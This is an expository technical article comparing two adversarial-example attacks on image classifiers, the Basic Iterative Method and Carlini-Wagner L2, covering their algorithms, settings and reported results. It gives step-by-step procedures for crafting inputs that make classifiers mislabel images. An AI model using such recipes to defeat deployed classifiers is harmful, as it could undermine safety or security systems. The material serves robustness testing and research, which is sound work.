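# The Basic Iterative Method and the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack: perturbation size and success rate in white-box and transfer settings

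## What is being compared: the attacks, the measurements and the attacker's knowledge

The Basic Iterative Method (BIM) and the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack make adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a model misclassifies them. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) introduced BIM in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, which studied whether altered images still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built their attack to test a defence called defensive distillation, and broke it. They suggested that anyone proposing a new defence should at least test it against their attack.

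Testing a classifier with either attack measures how large the changes to the image were and how often they worked. Neither measurement means much alone, since an attacker who can change the image without limit will always succeed. Both also depend on what the attacker knew about the model.

### From pixels to a loss

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of pixel values as input, with one number per pixel for a grey-scale image and three (red, green, blue) for a colour image. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Petrov and Hospedales, 2019) uses 224 × 224 colour images, which have 150,528 values each. A neural network uses these values to compute one score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The predicted label is the class with the highest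 probability, which is also the class with the highest logit.

Suppose a network has three classes, cat, dog and horse, and computes logits of 2, 1 and 0 for an image. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Only the gaps between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 10 to all three logits would change nothing. A gap of 1 between cat and dog means cat is 2.72 times as probable as dog. The Carlini-Wagner attack works directly on these gaps, while BIM works on the loss.

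The usual loss is cross-entropy. For an image x whose correct class is y, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to y:

J(x, y) = −log p(y | x)

The loss is 0.41 if the image above shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a horse. Training computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the network's weights and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attack holds the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels. This gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. If the rate is positive, brightening the pixel slightly raises the loss, and if it is negative, darkening the pixel slightly does. Backpropagation, which training also uses, computes all 150,528 rates in one pass, but it needs the weights.

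### What counts as a success

Ge, Chau and colleagues (2018), in *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, define an adversarial example by three conditions: the changed input x′ must be close to an original x, the classifier must label x correctly, and it must label x′ wrongly. Closeness is a proxy for whether a person would see the same thing in both, and Ge and colleagues know of no mathematical distance that measures this accurately. Some papers use the term more loosely. Kurakin and colleagues call every image their methods produce adversarial, while warning that none of the methods guarantees a misclassification. The number of "adversarial images" in such a paper is therefore the number of attempts, whether or not they succeeded.

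An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs a specific wrong label the attacker chose beforehand, which is harder. The original BIM is untargeted. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Kurakin and colleagues found that the untargeted attack can produce uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another, so they added a targeted variant that pushes the image towards the class with the lowest predicted probability.

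Carlini and Wagner evaluated only targeted attacks. They chose the target in three ways: at random, as the easiest wrong class to reach, and as the hardest. An experimenter can turn a targeted method into an untargeted one by running it once for each wrong class and keeping the smallest perturbation. Comparing untargeted BIM figures with targeted Carlini-Wagner figures does not show which attack is stronger, because the tasks differ.

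The success rate is the share of attacked inputs that end up misclassified or, in a targeted attack, classified as the chosen target. Studies differ in which inputs they attack. Petrov and Hospedales attacked just under 500 images that all five of their classifiers had labelled correctly with a confidence of at least 0.98. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports accuracy over a whole test set. One of its networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack closely related to BIM. The error rate under attack was therefore 54.2%, but the network already misclassified 12.7% of the images without an attack. Assuming that the attack corrected none of those mistakes, it changed the result for about 48% of the images the network had classified correctly.

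Transfer experiments, in which the attacker makes examples on one model and tries them on another, also require choosing which examples to count. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) includes a transfer rate computed only over examples that had already fooled the model they were made on. If an attacker starts with 100 images, fools the first model with 40 of them, and fools the second with 30 of those 40, this rate is 75%, while the rate over all the images is 30%. A weak attack can therefore have a high transfer rate if only the examples that fooled the first model are counted.

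### Measuring the perturbation

The perturbation δ is the difference between the changed input and the original, x′ − x, with one entry per pixel value. Two summaries of its size matter here:

L2 size: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

L-infinity size: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|

Suppose a perturbation changes the pixels of a four-pixel grey-scale image, with values from 0 to 255, by 2, −4, 4 and 0. Its L2 size is √(4 + 16 + 16 + 0) = 6, and its L-infinity size is 4, the largest single change. Changing the last pixel by 4 as well raises the L2 size to √52, about 7.2, but leaves the L-infinity size at 4. An L-infinity limit caps the change to each pixel separately, however many pixels change, while an L2 limit caps the combined change, so one pixel can change a lot if the others barely change. Carlini and Wagner decline to say which distance is best because none of them matches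 human perception perfectly.

The budget, written epsilon, is the limit an experimenter sets on the size of a perturbation. It must be small enough to leave the image's content intact. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may shift every pixel by more than half of its range can turn any image into a uniform grey, which no classifier can label correctly.

Papers write pixel values on two scales. Kurakin and colleagues use the integers from 0 to 255, as in an ordinary 8-bit image file, while Carlini and Wagner use 0 to 1. Dividing by 255 converts both L2 and L-infinity sizes from the larger scale to the smaller. The four-pixel perturbation above has an L2 size of 6/255, or 0.024, and an L-infinity size of 4/255, or 0.016. The common budget of 8/255 is 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale and 8 on the 0-to-255 scale.

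A single paper can use both scales. Mądry and colleagues use an epsilon of 0.3 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and an epsilon of 8 for CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 255. The MNIST budget is much larger, since 0.3 on the first scale equals 76.5 on the second.

The Inception networks that Petrov and Hospedales attacked take inputs between −1 and 1, a range twice as wide as the 0-to-1 scale, so a shift of 8 grey levels becomes 0.063. *Adversarial Defense based on Structure-to-Signal Autoencoders* (2018) divides each L2 size by the L2 norm of the original image, so the same perturbation gets a larger number on a dark picture than on a bright one. An 8-bit file cannot hold a change smaller than one grey level, or 0.004 on the 0-to-1 scale, so Petrov and Hospedales round the pixel values before testing. Rounding can undo a very small perturbation and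 make the classifier's answer correct again.

### What the attacker knows

The attacker in Carlini and Wagner's paper has the whole network, including its architecture and weights. Real attackers may have less. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) rank attackers by what they have. The strongest has the network and its training data. Next comes an attacker with the network alone, then one who can collect similar training data but doesn't know the architecture, then one who can only submit inputs and see the outputs. The weakest has only some recorded pairs of inputs and outputs. The word "architecture" can mislead here, because Papernot and colleagues include the weights in it, while most other papers use it only for the layout of the layers.

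That ranking also has no level for an attacker who knows the architecture and the training data but not the weights. The scheme in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) can describe this case because it treats the training data, input features, learning algorithm and learned parameters as separate items, each of which the attacker may know or have to approximate.

An attacker without the target's weights can compute gradients on a surrogate, a model the attacker controls, and try the resulting adversarial examples on the target. This works to the extent that the two models make the same mistakes. There are three settings, depending on what the attacker has access to.

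| Setting | Target's weights | Target's architecture | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box attack | Known | Known | Not needed |
| White-box transfer | Unknown | Known, and the surrogate copies it | From the same source as the target's |
| Black-box transfer | Unknown | Unknown | May or may not match the target's |

*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) contains a clear example of white-box transfer, with 102 classifiers that share an architecture and a training set and differ only in their random initial weights. In black-box transfer, the attacker picks a surrogate, perhaps a public model, without knowing whether it resembles the target closely enough. The attacker may still know a good deal about the data. For example, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) allows a black-box attacker to train on the target's own dataset or on another drawn from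 the same distribution.

The papers also differ in whether the attacker may query the target. Petrov and Hospedales study "one-shot" transfer, where the attacker gets no feedback and so cannot revise an example that fails. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) likewise allows no queries to the target while the attacker generates examples. The attacker in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) has no access to the target's internals or training data but can see the labels it produces.

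Papers label the attacker's knowledge inconsistently. When an attacker trains a fresh copy of the target's architecture on the target's kind of data, Ge and colleagues call the attack "translucent-box". Mądry and colleagues call attacks from an independently trained copy of their network "black-box", and *Game Theory for Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2021) uses "gray-box" for the same architecture with a different initialisation. Ge and colleagues reserve "black-box" for attackers who can only query the target, whereas *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) calls query attacks "gray-box" and transfer attacks "black-box". *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) applies "white-box" even to an attacker with only some information about the model or its training data.

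Two papers that both report "black-box success" may have given the attacker very different knowledge of the target. A reader has to find out from the experimental set-up whether the attacker had the target's weights, whether the surrogate shared the target's architecture, where the surrogate's training data came from, and whether the attacker saw any of the target's outputs.

### One gradient step, and two kinds of search

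BIM extends the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). FGSM computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only the sign of each entry, and shifts every pixel value by epsilon in that direction: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)). The method is motivated by linear models, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels. With n pixel values and weights of average magnitude m, the shift changes the score by εmn, which can be large when there are many pixels even though none changes by more than epsilon. On MNIST, with an epsilon of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%. Later work casts doubt on their view that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly.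 *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network is less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. This makes a single long step in a direction computed at the start a crude way to raise the loss. BIM instead takes many short steps, recomputes the gradient before each, and clips the result so that no pixel ends up more than epsilon from its original value.

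BIM keeps the form of the question that FGSM asks. The experimenter fixes epsilon, and the attack looks for an error within it by pushing the loss as high as it can:

maximise J(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack turns the problem round, starting from a form that Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, use as their general description of the task. The error is now the requirement, and the size of the change is what the attack tries to reduce:

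minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to the classifier giving x + δ the target label

In practice Carlini and Wagner replace the strict requirement with a weighted penalty, so their attack can fail too. But BIM shows whether the attack succeeds on each image at the chosen epsilon, which gives a success rate for the test set, while Carlini-Wagner gives a distance for each image on which it succeeds.

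## Running the Basic Iterative Method

To run BIM, an experimenter needs the classifier's weights, an image x with its correct label y, a budget ε, a step size α (alpha) and a number of iterations. The procedure of Kurakin and colleagues has five steps:

1. Start from the unchanged image, x₀ = x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss J(xₜ, y) with respect to each pixel value of the current image xₜ.
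3. Add α to every pixel value with a positive gradient entry, and subtract α from every one with a negative entry.
4. Clip the result. Bring any value more than ε from its original back to that limit, and any value below 0 or above 255 back into the valid range.
5. Return to step 2 until the iterations run out.

In symbols:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)))

For a pixel value that was originally p and has just moved to v, the clipping rule is:

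Clip(v) = min{255, p + ε, max{0, p − ε, v}}

With α equal to ε and a single iteration, this is FGSM followed by a clip to the valid pixel range.

Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 on the 0-to-255 scale, so each step changes a pixel value by one grey level, and ran min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) iterations. They chose that number heuristically. It gives a pixel enough steps to reach the limit ε and restricts the amount of computation, since every iteration needs its own backpropagation pass. The rule allows 25% more steps than a pixel needs to reach the limit when ε is at most 16, and four more steps when ε is larger.

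### A worked case with a budget of 8

For ε = 8, the rule gives the smaller of 12 and 10, so the attack takes ten steps. Suppose a pixel value starts at 120 and its gradient entry is positive at every step. The value rises by one level per step and reaches 128 after eight steps. The ninth and tenth steps each raise it to 129, and clipping returns it to 128. A value that starts at 250 reaches 255 after five steps and stays there, because 255 is the maximum in an 8-bit image, although the budget alone would allow 258.

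The sign of a gradient entry can change as the image changes. If two of the ten steps go down instead of up, the pixel that started at 120 ends no higher than 126. In examples with a budget of 32, Kurakin and colleagues noticed that the iterative methods do not always finish on the edge of the allowed region.

### Why almost every pixel moves

The sign function discards the size of each gradient entry, so every pixel moves by α, however much it affects the loss, unless its entry is exactly zero. This has no drawback under an L-infinity limit, because the limit applies to each pixel separately. Using only the sign also makes the step size easier to choose, because α is a fixed number of grey levels whatever the scale of the gradient. Mądry and colleagues give this easier choice as their reason for using sign steps.

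Pixels whose gradient keeps the same sign therefore reach the limit, and the algorithm does not reward leaving a pixel unchanged, so the L2 size becomes large. If all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image end 8 levels from where they began, the L2 size is 8 × √150,528, or about 3,104 (12.2 on the 0-to-1 scale). If half the values had not moved, the L2 size would still be 71% of this maximum.

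*Interpretable BoW Networks for Adversarial Example Detection* (2019) reports mean L2 perturbation sizes for FGSM and for BIM run for a fixed number of iterations. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the means were 2.74 for FGSM and 2.12 for BIM. On MNIST, they were 7.45 and 6.73. FGSM moves almost every pixel by the full ε, so its L2 size is close to the largest the budget allows. If both attacks had the same budget, BIM reached about 77% of the maximum L2 size on CIFAR-10 and 90% on MNIST.

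### Choosing the step size, the iterations and the budget

The three settings depend on one another. Without clipping, a pixel can move by at most α times the number of iterations. If this product is less than ε, the attack cannot use its full budget. For example, five steps of 1 change no pixel by more than 5, so raising ε from 5 to 8 would make no difference. With a large α, the attack reaches the limit sooner but searches more coarsely. When α and ε are both 8, a pixel whose value is not near the ends of the range can only keep that value or differ from it by exactly 8.

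Later work uses very different settings from the original ones. The sample code in *Torchattacks* (2020), a library of attacks for the PyTorch framework, takes four steps of 1 for a budget of 4, so a pixel reaches the limit only if its gradient never changes sign. In the appendix to *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2020) set the step size to α = 0.15ε. They take 20 steps in white-box attacks and 10 in transfer attacks, where a long run may overfit the example to the surrogate. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025), which attacks models that process images and text together, uses up to 500 steps. The last column below shows α times the number of iterations, divided by ε.

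| Source | ε (0–255) | α (0–255) | Iterations | Possible movement ÷ ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues | 8 | 1 | 10 | 1.25 |
| *Torchattacks*, sample code | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 2 | 7 or 20 | 1.75 or 5 |
| Dong and colleagues, white-box | varies | 0.15ε | 20 | 3 |
| *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile*, strongest setting | 8 | 1.2 | 500 | 75 |

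More iterations usually strengthen the attack, but each adds less than the one before. Mądry and colleagues found that over repeated runs of a close relative of BIM, the loss rose steadily and then flattened after a small number of steps. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained to resist such attacks, kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps, and the 45.8% given earlier under twenty steps. Other settings did not lower accuracy significantly below 45.8%. A tester can double the iterations to check whether the success rate rises. If it does, the shorter run underestimated the attack.

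A larger perturbation budget never lowers an ideal attacker's success rate, since every perturbation allowed before is still allowed. This isn't guaranteed for BIM, because it follows local gradients and may miss an adversarial example within the budget.

### Stopping at the first error

The original procedure runs every iteration, even if the classifier mislabels the image early on. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) point out in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* that the experimenter can instead stop at the first misclassification. Later papers often use BIM-A for the version that stops early and BIM-B for the version that runs every iteration.

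Stopping early does not lower the success rate, since an image leaves the loop only once the attack has worked. It does change the reported size a great deal. These are the mean L2 sizes that *Interpretable BoW Networks for Adversarial Example Detection* gives for ordinary networks on four datasets (Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, SVHN photographs of house numbers):

| Dataset | Stop at first error | Fixed iterations |
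|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.67 | 6.73 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.01 | 4.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.46 | 2.12 |
| SVHN | 1.02 | 6.16 |

The fixed run produced perturbations between 2.5 and 6 times as large as those from early stopping. The gap also depends on the network, and on the paper's modified MNIST network the two versions averaged 3.30 and 3.45. The stopping rule can affect the average L2 size more than the choice of attack does, so a paper that reports this size for BIM without stating the rule omits important information. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the Carlini-Wagner attack averaged 0.35, a quarter less than BIM with early stopping and a sixth of BIM without it.

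If the attack stops at the first misclassification, the image lies only just across the boundary between two classes, so rounding its pixel values may undo the misclassification. The size of the perturbation also depends on the step size α, because the last step can overshoot the boundary by up to one full step. To get an even smaller perturbation, an experimenter can also search over ε, as Dong and colleagues do.

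### The original results on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues tested BIM on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, using a ready-trained Inception v3 network and budgets from 2 to 128. They compared it with FGSM and with their targeted variant, the least-likely-class version. With y_LL as the least probable class for the original image, each of its steps is:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ − α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y_LL)))

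The minus sign lowers the loss for the chosen class, where BIM raises the loss for the correct one.

FGSM halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest budgets. Accuracy then hardly changed up to a budget of 32, and fell slowly to almost zero at 128, where the noise made the images unrecognisable to people as well. BIM did better than FGSM at budgets below about 48 and stopped improving beyond that. Kurakin and colleagues kept to budgets of 16 or less in the rest of the paper because people see such perturbations as slight noise, if at all.

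The same three researchers, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), published exact figures for a standard Inception v3 a few months later in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They report top-1 and top-5 accuracy on the validation set. Top-1 accuracy counts an image as correct if the right class has the highest score, and top-5 accuracy if the right class is among the five highest.

| Budget | BIM, top-1 | BIM, top-5 | Least-likely class, top-1 | Least-likely class, top-5 |
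|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 78.3% | 94.1% | 78.3% | 94.1% |
| 2 | 31.4% | 43.1% | 23.3% | 49.3% |
| 4 | 28.1% | 34.8% | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| 8 | 26.4% | 30.2% | 1.8% | 7.8% |
| 16 | 25.9% | 28.8% | 0.7% | 4.4% |

BIM achieves most of its effect at a budget of 2. Raising the budget to 16 lowers accuracy by only another 5.5 percentage points, and the model still classifies about a quarter of the images correctly. The least-likely-class version has a similar effect at a budget of 2, but at 16 it causes errors on nearly every image. These columns count any wrong label as an error, whether or not it is the class the attack aimed for, so the two versions can be compared directly. The least-likely-class results show that perturbations within a budget of 16 can cause errors on almost all the images, and BIM fails to find many of them.

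The gap between the two BIM columns also narrows as the budget grows. At a budget of 16, only 2.9% of images have the right class in second to fifth place. On the rest, the attack either pushes the right class out of the top five or leaves it first. The search seems to make no progress on certain images, rather than running out of budget, though these accuracies don't show why. The pattern was not limited to one network. With a budget of 16 and 1,000 images, BIM produced error rates of 73% to 79% on four separately trained Inception networks, while the least-likely-class version reached 99% or more on all four. Robustness tests that use BIM on a dataset with many classes should also include a targeted version, because accuracy that survives BIM alone may reflect a weakness in the attack.

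In the 2016 experiments with printed and photographed images, BIM's perturbations survived less well than FGSM's. On 102 randomly chosen images, BIM with a budget of 16 cut top-1 accuracy to 28.4% on the image files, but only to 49.0% on photographs of printouts. For FGSM, accuracy was 36.3% on the files and 36.4% on the photographs. Among the images that had fooled the classifier as files, 40.4% of BIM's no longer did so as photographs, compared with 12.5% of FGSM's. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative methods rely on subtler patterns, which printing and photography destroy more easily. Blur, added noise and JPEG compression also undid iterative attacks, as many as 80% to 90% of the successful ones in some tests.

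### Random starts and projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), a close relative of BIM. PGD repeats the same sign steps but starts from a random point within the perturbation budget instead of from the original image.

Some descriptions distinguish BIM from PGD differently. For example, *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) says that PGD projects each result back into the allowed region "instead of clipping". Projection moves a result to the nearest allowed point, which under an L-infinity limit is the same point that clipping gives. Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018) explain this equivalence in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* and implement BIM as PGD with an L-infinity limit and no random start, although their PGD entry still names projection as the main difference. The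 *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) explains that in CleverHans, another library, the two attacks have the same main settings and PGD adds a switch for the random start.

A random start lets the experimenter attack the same image several times and keep the best result. Repeating BIM gives the same result each time because it starts at the same point and follows the same path. On an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attack, one 40-step run of PGD, which starts randomly, reduced accuracy to 93.2%. With twenty restarts, accuracy fell to 90.4% using 40 steps and 89.3% using 100.

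Starting at the original image can also stop an attack altogether. The version of BIM in *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* tries to increase the mean squared difference between the model's internal representations of the changed and original images, instead of a classification loss. At the first step the two images are identical, so the difference and its gradient are both zero. The sign of zero is zero, so no pixel changes. As printed, the algorithm would therefore return the original image after 500 iterations. Code that does find adversarial examples this way must either depart from the printed steps or rely on rounding errors to make the first gradient nonzero, which the sign function would turn into full-sized steps.

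### L2 versions and toolbox defaults

Dong and colleagues also use BIM with an L2 budget. This version replaces the sign of the gradient with the gradient divided by its L2 norm, so each step has L2 length α and pixels with small gradient entries barely change. If the perturbation's L2 norm exceeds the budget, the attack scales all its entries down by the same factor. With a budget of 3, the earlier four-pixel perturbation of 2, −4, 4 and 0, whose L2 norm is 6, becomes 1, −2, 2 and 0. An L2 epsilon of 3 is therefore not directly comparable to an L-infinity epsilon of 3.

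Two papers that used BIM from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library from IBM, may have run different attacks. Petrov and Hospedales, who cite version 0.2.2, report that the toolbox's BIM did not clip after each iteration by default, though the user could turn clipping on. Nicolae and colleagues describe a BIM in version 1.0.0 that returns to the allowed region at every step.

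Petrov and Hospedales took 100 steps of size 1 and clipped only the finished images, to budgets from 0 to 150. One run then gives results for every budget, but the attack computes most of its gradients at images outside a small budget. Suppose the budget is 8, and a pixel value of 120 rises one level in each of the first 60 steps and falls one level in each of the last 40. If the attack clips only at the end, the pixel ends at 140 and is clipped to 128. If it clips at every step, the pixel stops rising at 128 and then falls to 112, the opposite end of its range. In a real run the gradients would also differ, because the two versions compute them at different images. Results from clipping only at the end are therefore a poor guide to what BIM can do at a small budget.

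Toolbox defaults also differ in which label the attack pushes away from. Kurakin and colleagues use the correct label, while Nicolae and colleagues' untargeted attacks use the label the classifier currently predicts unless the user supplies another. These labels are the same when the classifier is right. When it is wrong, pushing away from the predicted label can lead to the correct one, which raises the measured accuracy. Nicolae and colleagues also describe the original BIM as aimed at the least likely class, but that was Kurakin and colleagues' separate targeted version. On the Inception v3 network above, confusing these two versions would mean the difference between 25.9% and 0.7% accuracy at a budget of 16.

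## Running the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack

The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack looks for the smallest perturbation δ that makes the classifier give x + δ a chosen target label t, while every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. Gradient methods cannot work on the label requirement directly. The label stays the same under most small changes to the image and then switches abruptly, so it gives the search no slope to follow. Carlini and Wagner replace the requirement with a penalty f, a function that is positive when the classifier outputs some other class and falls to zero or below when it outputs t. The attack then minimises a weighted sum of the squared L2 size and the penalty:

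‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

The constant c sets the weight of the penalty relative to distance. The earlier L-BFGS attack by Szegedy and colleagues, named after its optimiser, combined distance with a cross-entropy penalty in the same way. Carlini and Wagner changed the penalty, the optimiser and the method of keeping pixel values valid.

### The logit margin and kappa

Write Z(x′)ᵢ for the logit of class i on the changed image x′. The penalty is:

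f(x′) = max(max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ)

The inner maximum is the highest logit among all classes except the target. Subtracting the target's logit from it gives the margin by which the target is behind. If the logits are 6.0, 4.5 and 1.0 and the second class is the target, the penalty is 6.0 − 4.5 = 1.5. Raising the second logit or lowering the first reduces the penalty, while the third has no effect unless it exceeds the first.

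Some steps later the logits are 4.8, 5.0 and 1.2, so the target leads by 0.2. If the confidence parameter κ (kappa) is 0, the penalty is 0 and has no gradient. Only the distance term then changes the image, pulling it back towards the original until the target loses its lead. This keeps the result close to the boundary between the classes. If κ is 2, the penalty is −0.2 and can still fall, so the attack keeps increasing the target's lead until it reaches 2, for example at logits of 4.0, 6.0 and 1.2. The target is then e², or about 7.4, times as probable as the next most probable class.

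A larger κ usually requires a larger perturbation. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 to find the smallest perturbation and raise it to find examples that also fool other models. The effect of a given κ depends on the size of the network's logits. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits summed to an average of 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a defensively distilled one, so a logit lead of 2 is substantial on the first network but negligible on the second.

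The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* defines κ as the margin an example needs to count as a success. With a high κ, an image can therefore count as a failure even though the classifier mislabels it.

The untargeted version pushes the correct class y below its best rival, whichever that is. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, write its penalty as:

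f(x′) = max(Z(x′)ᵧ − max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ y}, −κ)

Carlini and Wagner consider this faster but often less accurate than attacking every wrong class in turn and keeping the closest result.

### Keeping pixel values valid

BIM keeps pixel values in range by clipping them after each step. This can work poorly with an optimiser that carries information from one step to the next, because clipping changes the image without changing that information. Another option is to clip only inside the penalty. Then a value that has gone well past 1 can get stuck, because small changes to it no longer affect the penalty.

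The Carlini-Wagner attack instead optimises a new variable w, with one entry per pixel value, and computes the image from it:

x′ᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, so x′ᵢ always lies between 0 and 1. A pixel value of 0.9 corresponds to w = 1.10, and raising w to 3 only increases the pixel value to 0.998.

The same step in w changes some pixels much more than others. A pixel's value x′ changes at a rate of 2x′(1 − x′) per unit of w, which is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel and about 0.02 for a pixel at 0.99. A value of exactly 0 or 1 would need an infinite w, so Carlini and Wagner scale by slightly more than ½ in practice.

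With this substitution, the full objective is:

minimise over w: ‖½(tanh(w) + 1) − x‖₂² + c · f(½(tanh(w) + 1))

### One search, from one or several starting points

For a fixed c, the attack starts with the w that reproduces the original image and repeatedly adjusts it to lower the objective. Carlini and Wagner use Adam, an optimiser common in network training, which sets the step for each variable from running averages of its recent gradients. In their tests, gradient descent with and without momentum produced equally good examples but took far more steps than Adam.

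The attack may find the closest successful image before the last step, so the code should store it. According to Nicolae and colleagues, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox keeps the successful example with the smallest norm. Its implementation replaces the original's Adam optimizer with gradient descent and a line search that halves or doubles the step size as needed.

Any of these optimisers can settle in a local minimum, where every small change makes the objective worse although a better solution exists elsewhere. Carlini and Wagner therefore repeat the search from several random starting points, drawn from a ball around the original image whose radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far.

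### The search over c

If c is too small, the distance term dominates the objective and the classifier's prediction never changes. If c is too large, the attack succeeds with a needlessly large perturbation. Carlini and Wagner tried values from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST. The attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. It always succeeded with c above 1, but found larger perturbations. They therefore look for the smallest c that works. The resulting distance was within 5% of the distance at the best c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

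As a simplified example, suppose the margin starts at 1.5, as above, and falls by 3 for each unit of L2 distance in the best direction. The attack then needs a distance of 0.5. At a shorter distance d, the objective is d² + c(1.5 − 3d), which is lowest at d = 1.5c. If c is less than ⅓, the optimiser stops short of 0.5 and the attack fails. The search below starts with c at 0.01, multiplies it by ten until the attack first succeeds, and then halves the interval between the highest c that failed and the lowest that succeeded.

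| Search | c | Distance reached | Penalty left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.455 | Fails |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 1.05 | Fails |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Succeeds |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0 | Succeeds |
| 5 | 0.325 | 0.4875 | 0.0375 | Fails |
| 6 | 0.4375 | 0.5 | 0 | Succeeds |

Three more searches would place the threshold between 0.325 and 0.339. In this case every successful c gives the same distance because the margin falls in a straight line. On a real network the margin doesn't fall in a straight line, and a large c makes the first steps follow the direction that lowers the penalty fastest, even if another direction leads to a closer adversarial example.

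The search for c has to run separately for each image. When Rony and colleagues ran the attack on MNIST with nine searches per image, the best c ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. Networks trained to resist attack often needed a higher c than ordinary networks did. CleverHans users can fix c to save time, but no single value suits all the images.

### Why the penalty uses logits

Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties on 1,000 MNIST cases, using the tanh variable and two other ways of keeping pixels valid. The table gives the results with the tanh variable. The mean perturbation sizes are for randomly chosen targets and include only successful attacks. A "smoothed" penalty replaces the sharp corner at zero with a gradual curve.

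| Penalty | Mean size, random target | Success, random target | Success, hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.35 | 100% | 100% |
| Probability margin | 3.22 | 44% | 18% |
| Smoothed probability margin | 3.47 | 44% | 17% |
| 0.5 minus the target's probability | 4.03 | 55% | 24% |
| Logarithm of the target's probability, rescaled | 3.58 | 100% | 100% |
| Logit margin | 3.47 | 100% | 100% |
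| Smoothed logit margin | 3.53 | 100% | 100% |

The probability margin has the smallest mean perturbation, 3.22, but this excludes the 56% of cases where it failed, which were probably the harder ones. Among the penalties that always succeeded, the logit margin gave the smallest perturbations and cross-entropy the largest.

The paper labels these sizes as L2 distortion, but they are probably not plain L2 distances. Elsewhere in the paper, the finished attack has a mean L2 distance of 1.76 on MNIST with random targets. Squaring that gives 3.1, which is fairly close to the 3.47 here. If the test recorded squared distances, the perturbations found with cross-entropy were about 12% larger than those found with the logit margin, rather than 25%.

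The method of keeping pixels valid mattered less. With the logit margin, the mean perturbation was 3.47 for the tanh variable, 3.41 for clipping after every step and 4.11 for clipping inside the penalty. The tanh variable came close to the smallest mean, and it works with any optimiser.

The probability-based penalties failed because their gradient almost vanishes near the original image. If the target's logit is 14 below that of the correct class, its probability is less than one in a million. Narrowing the gap to 13 raises that probability by only about 0.0000014. Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit changes almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example. Along the same line, its probability follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at first and steep near the decision boundary.

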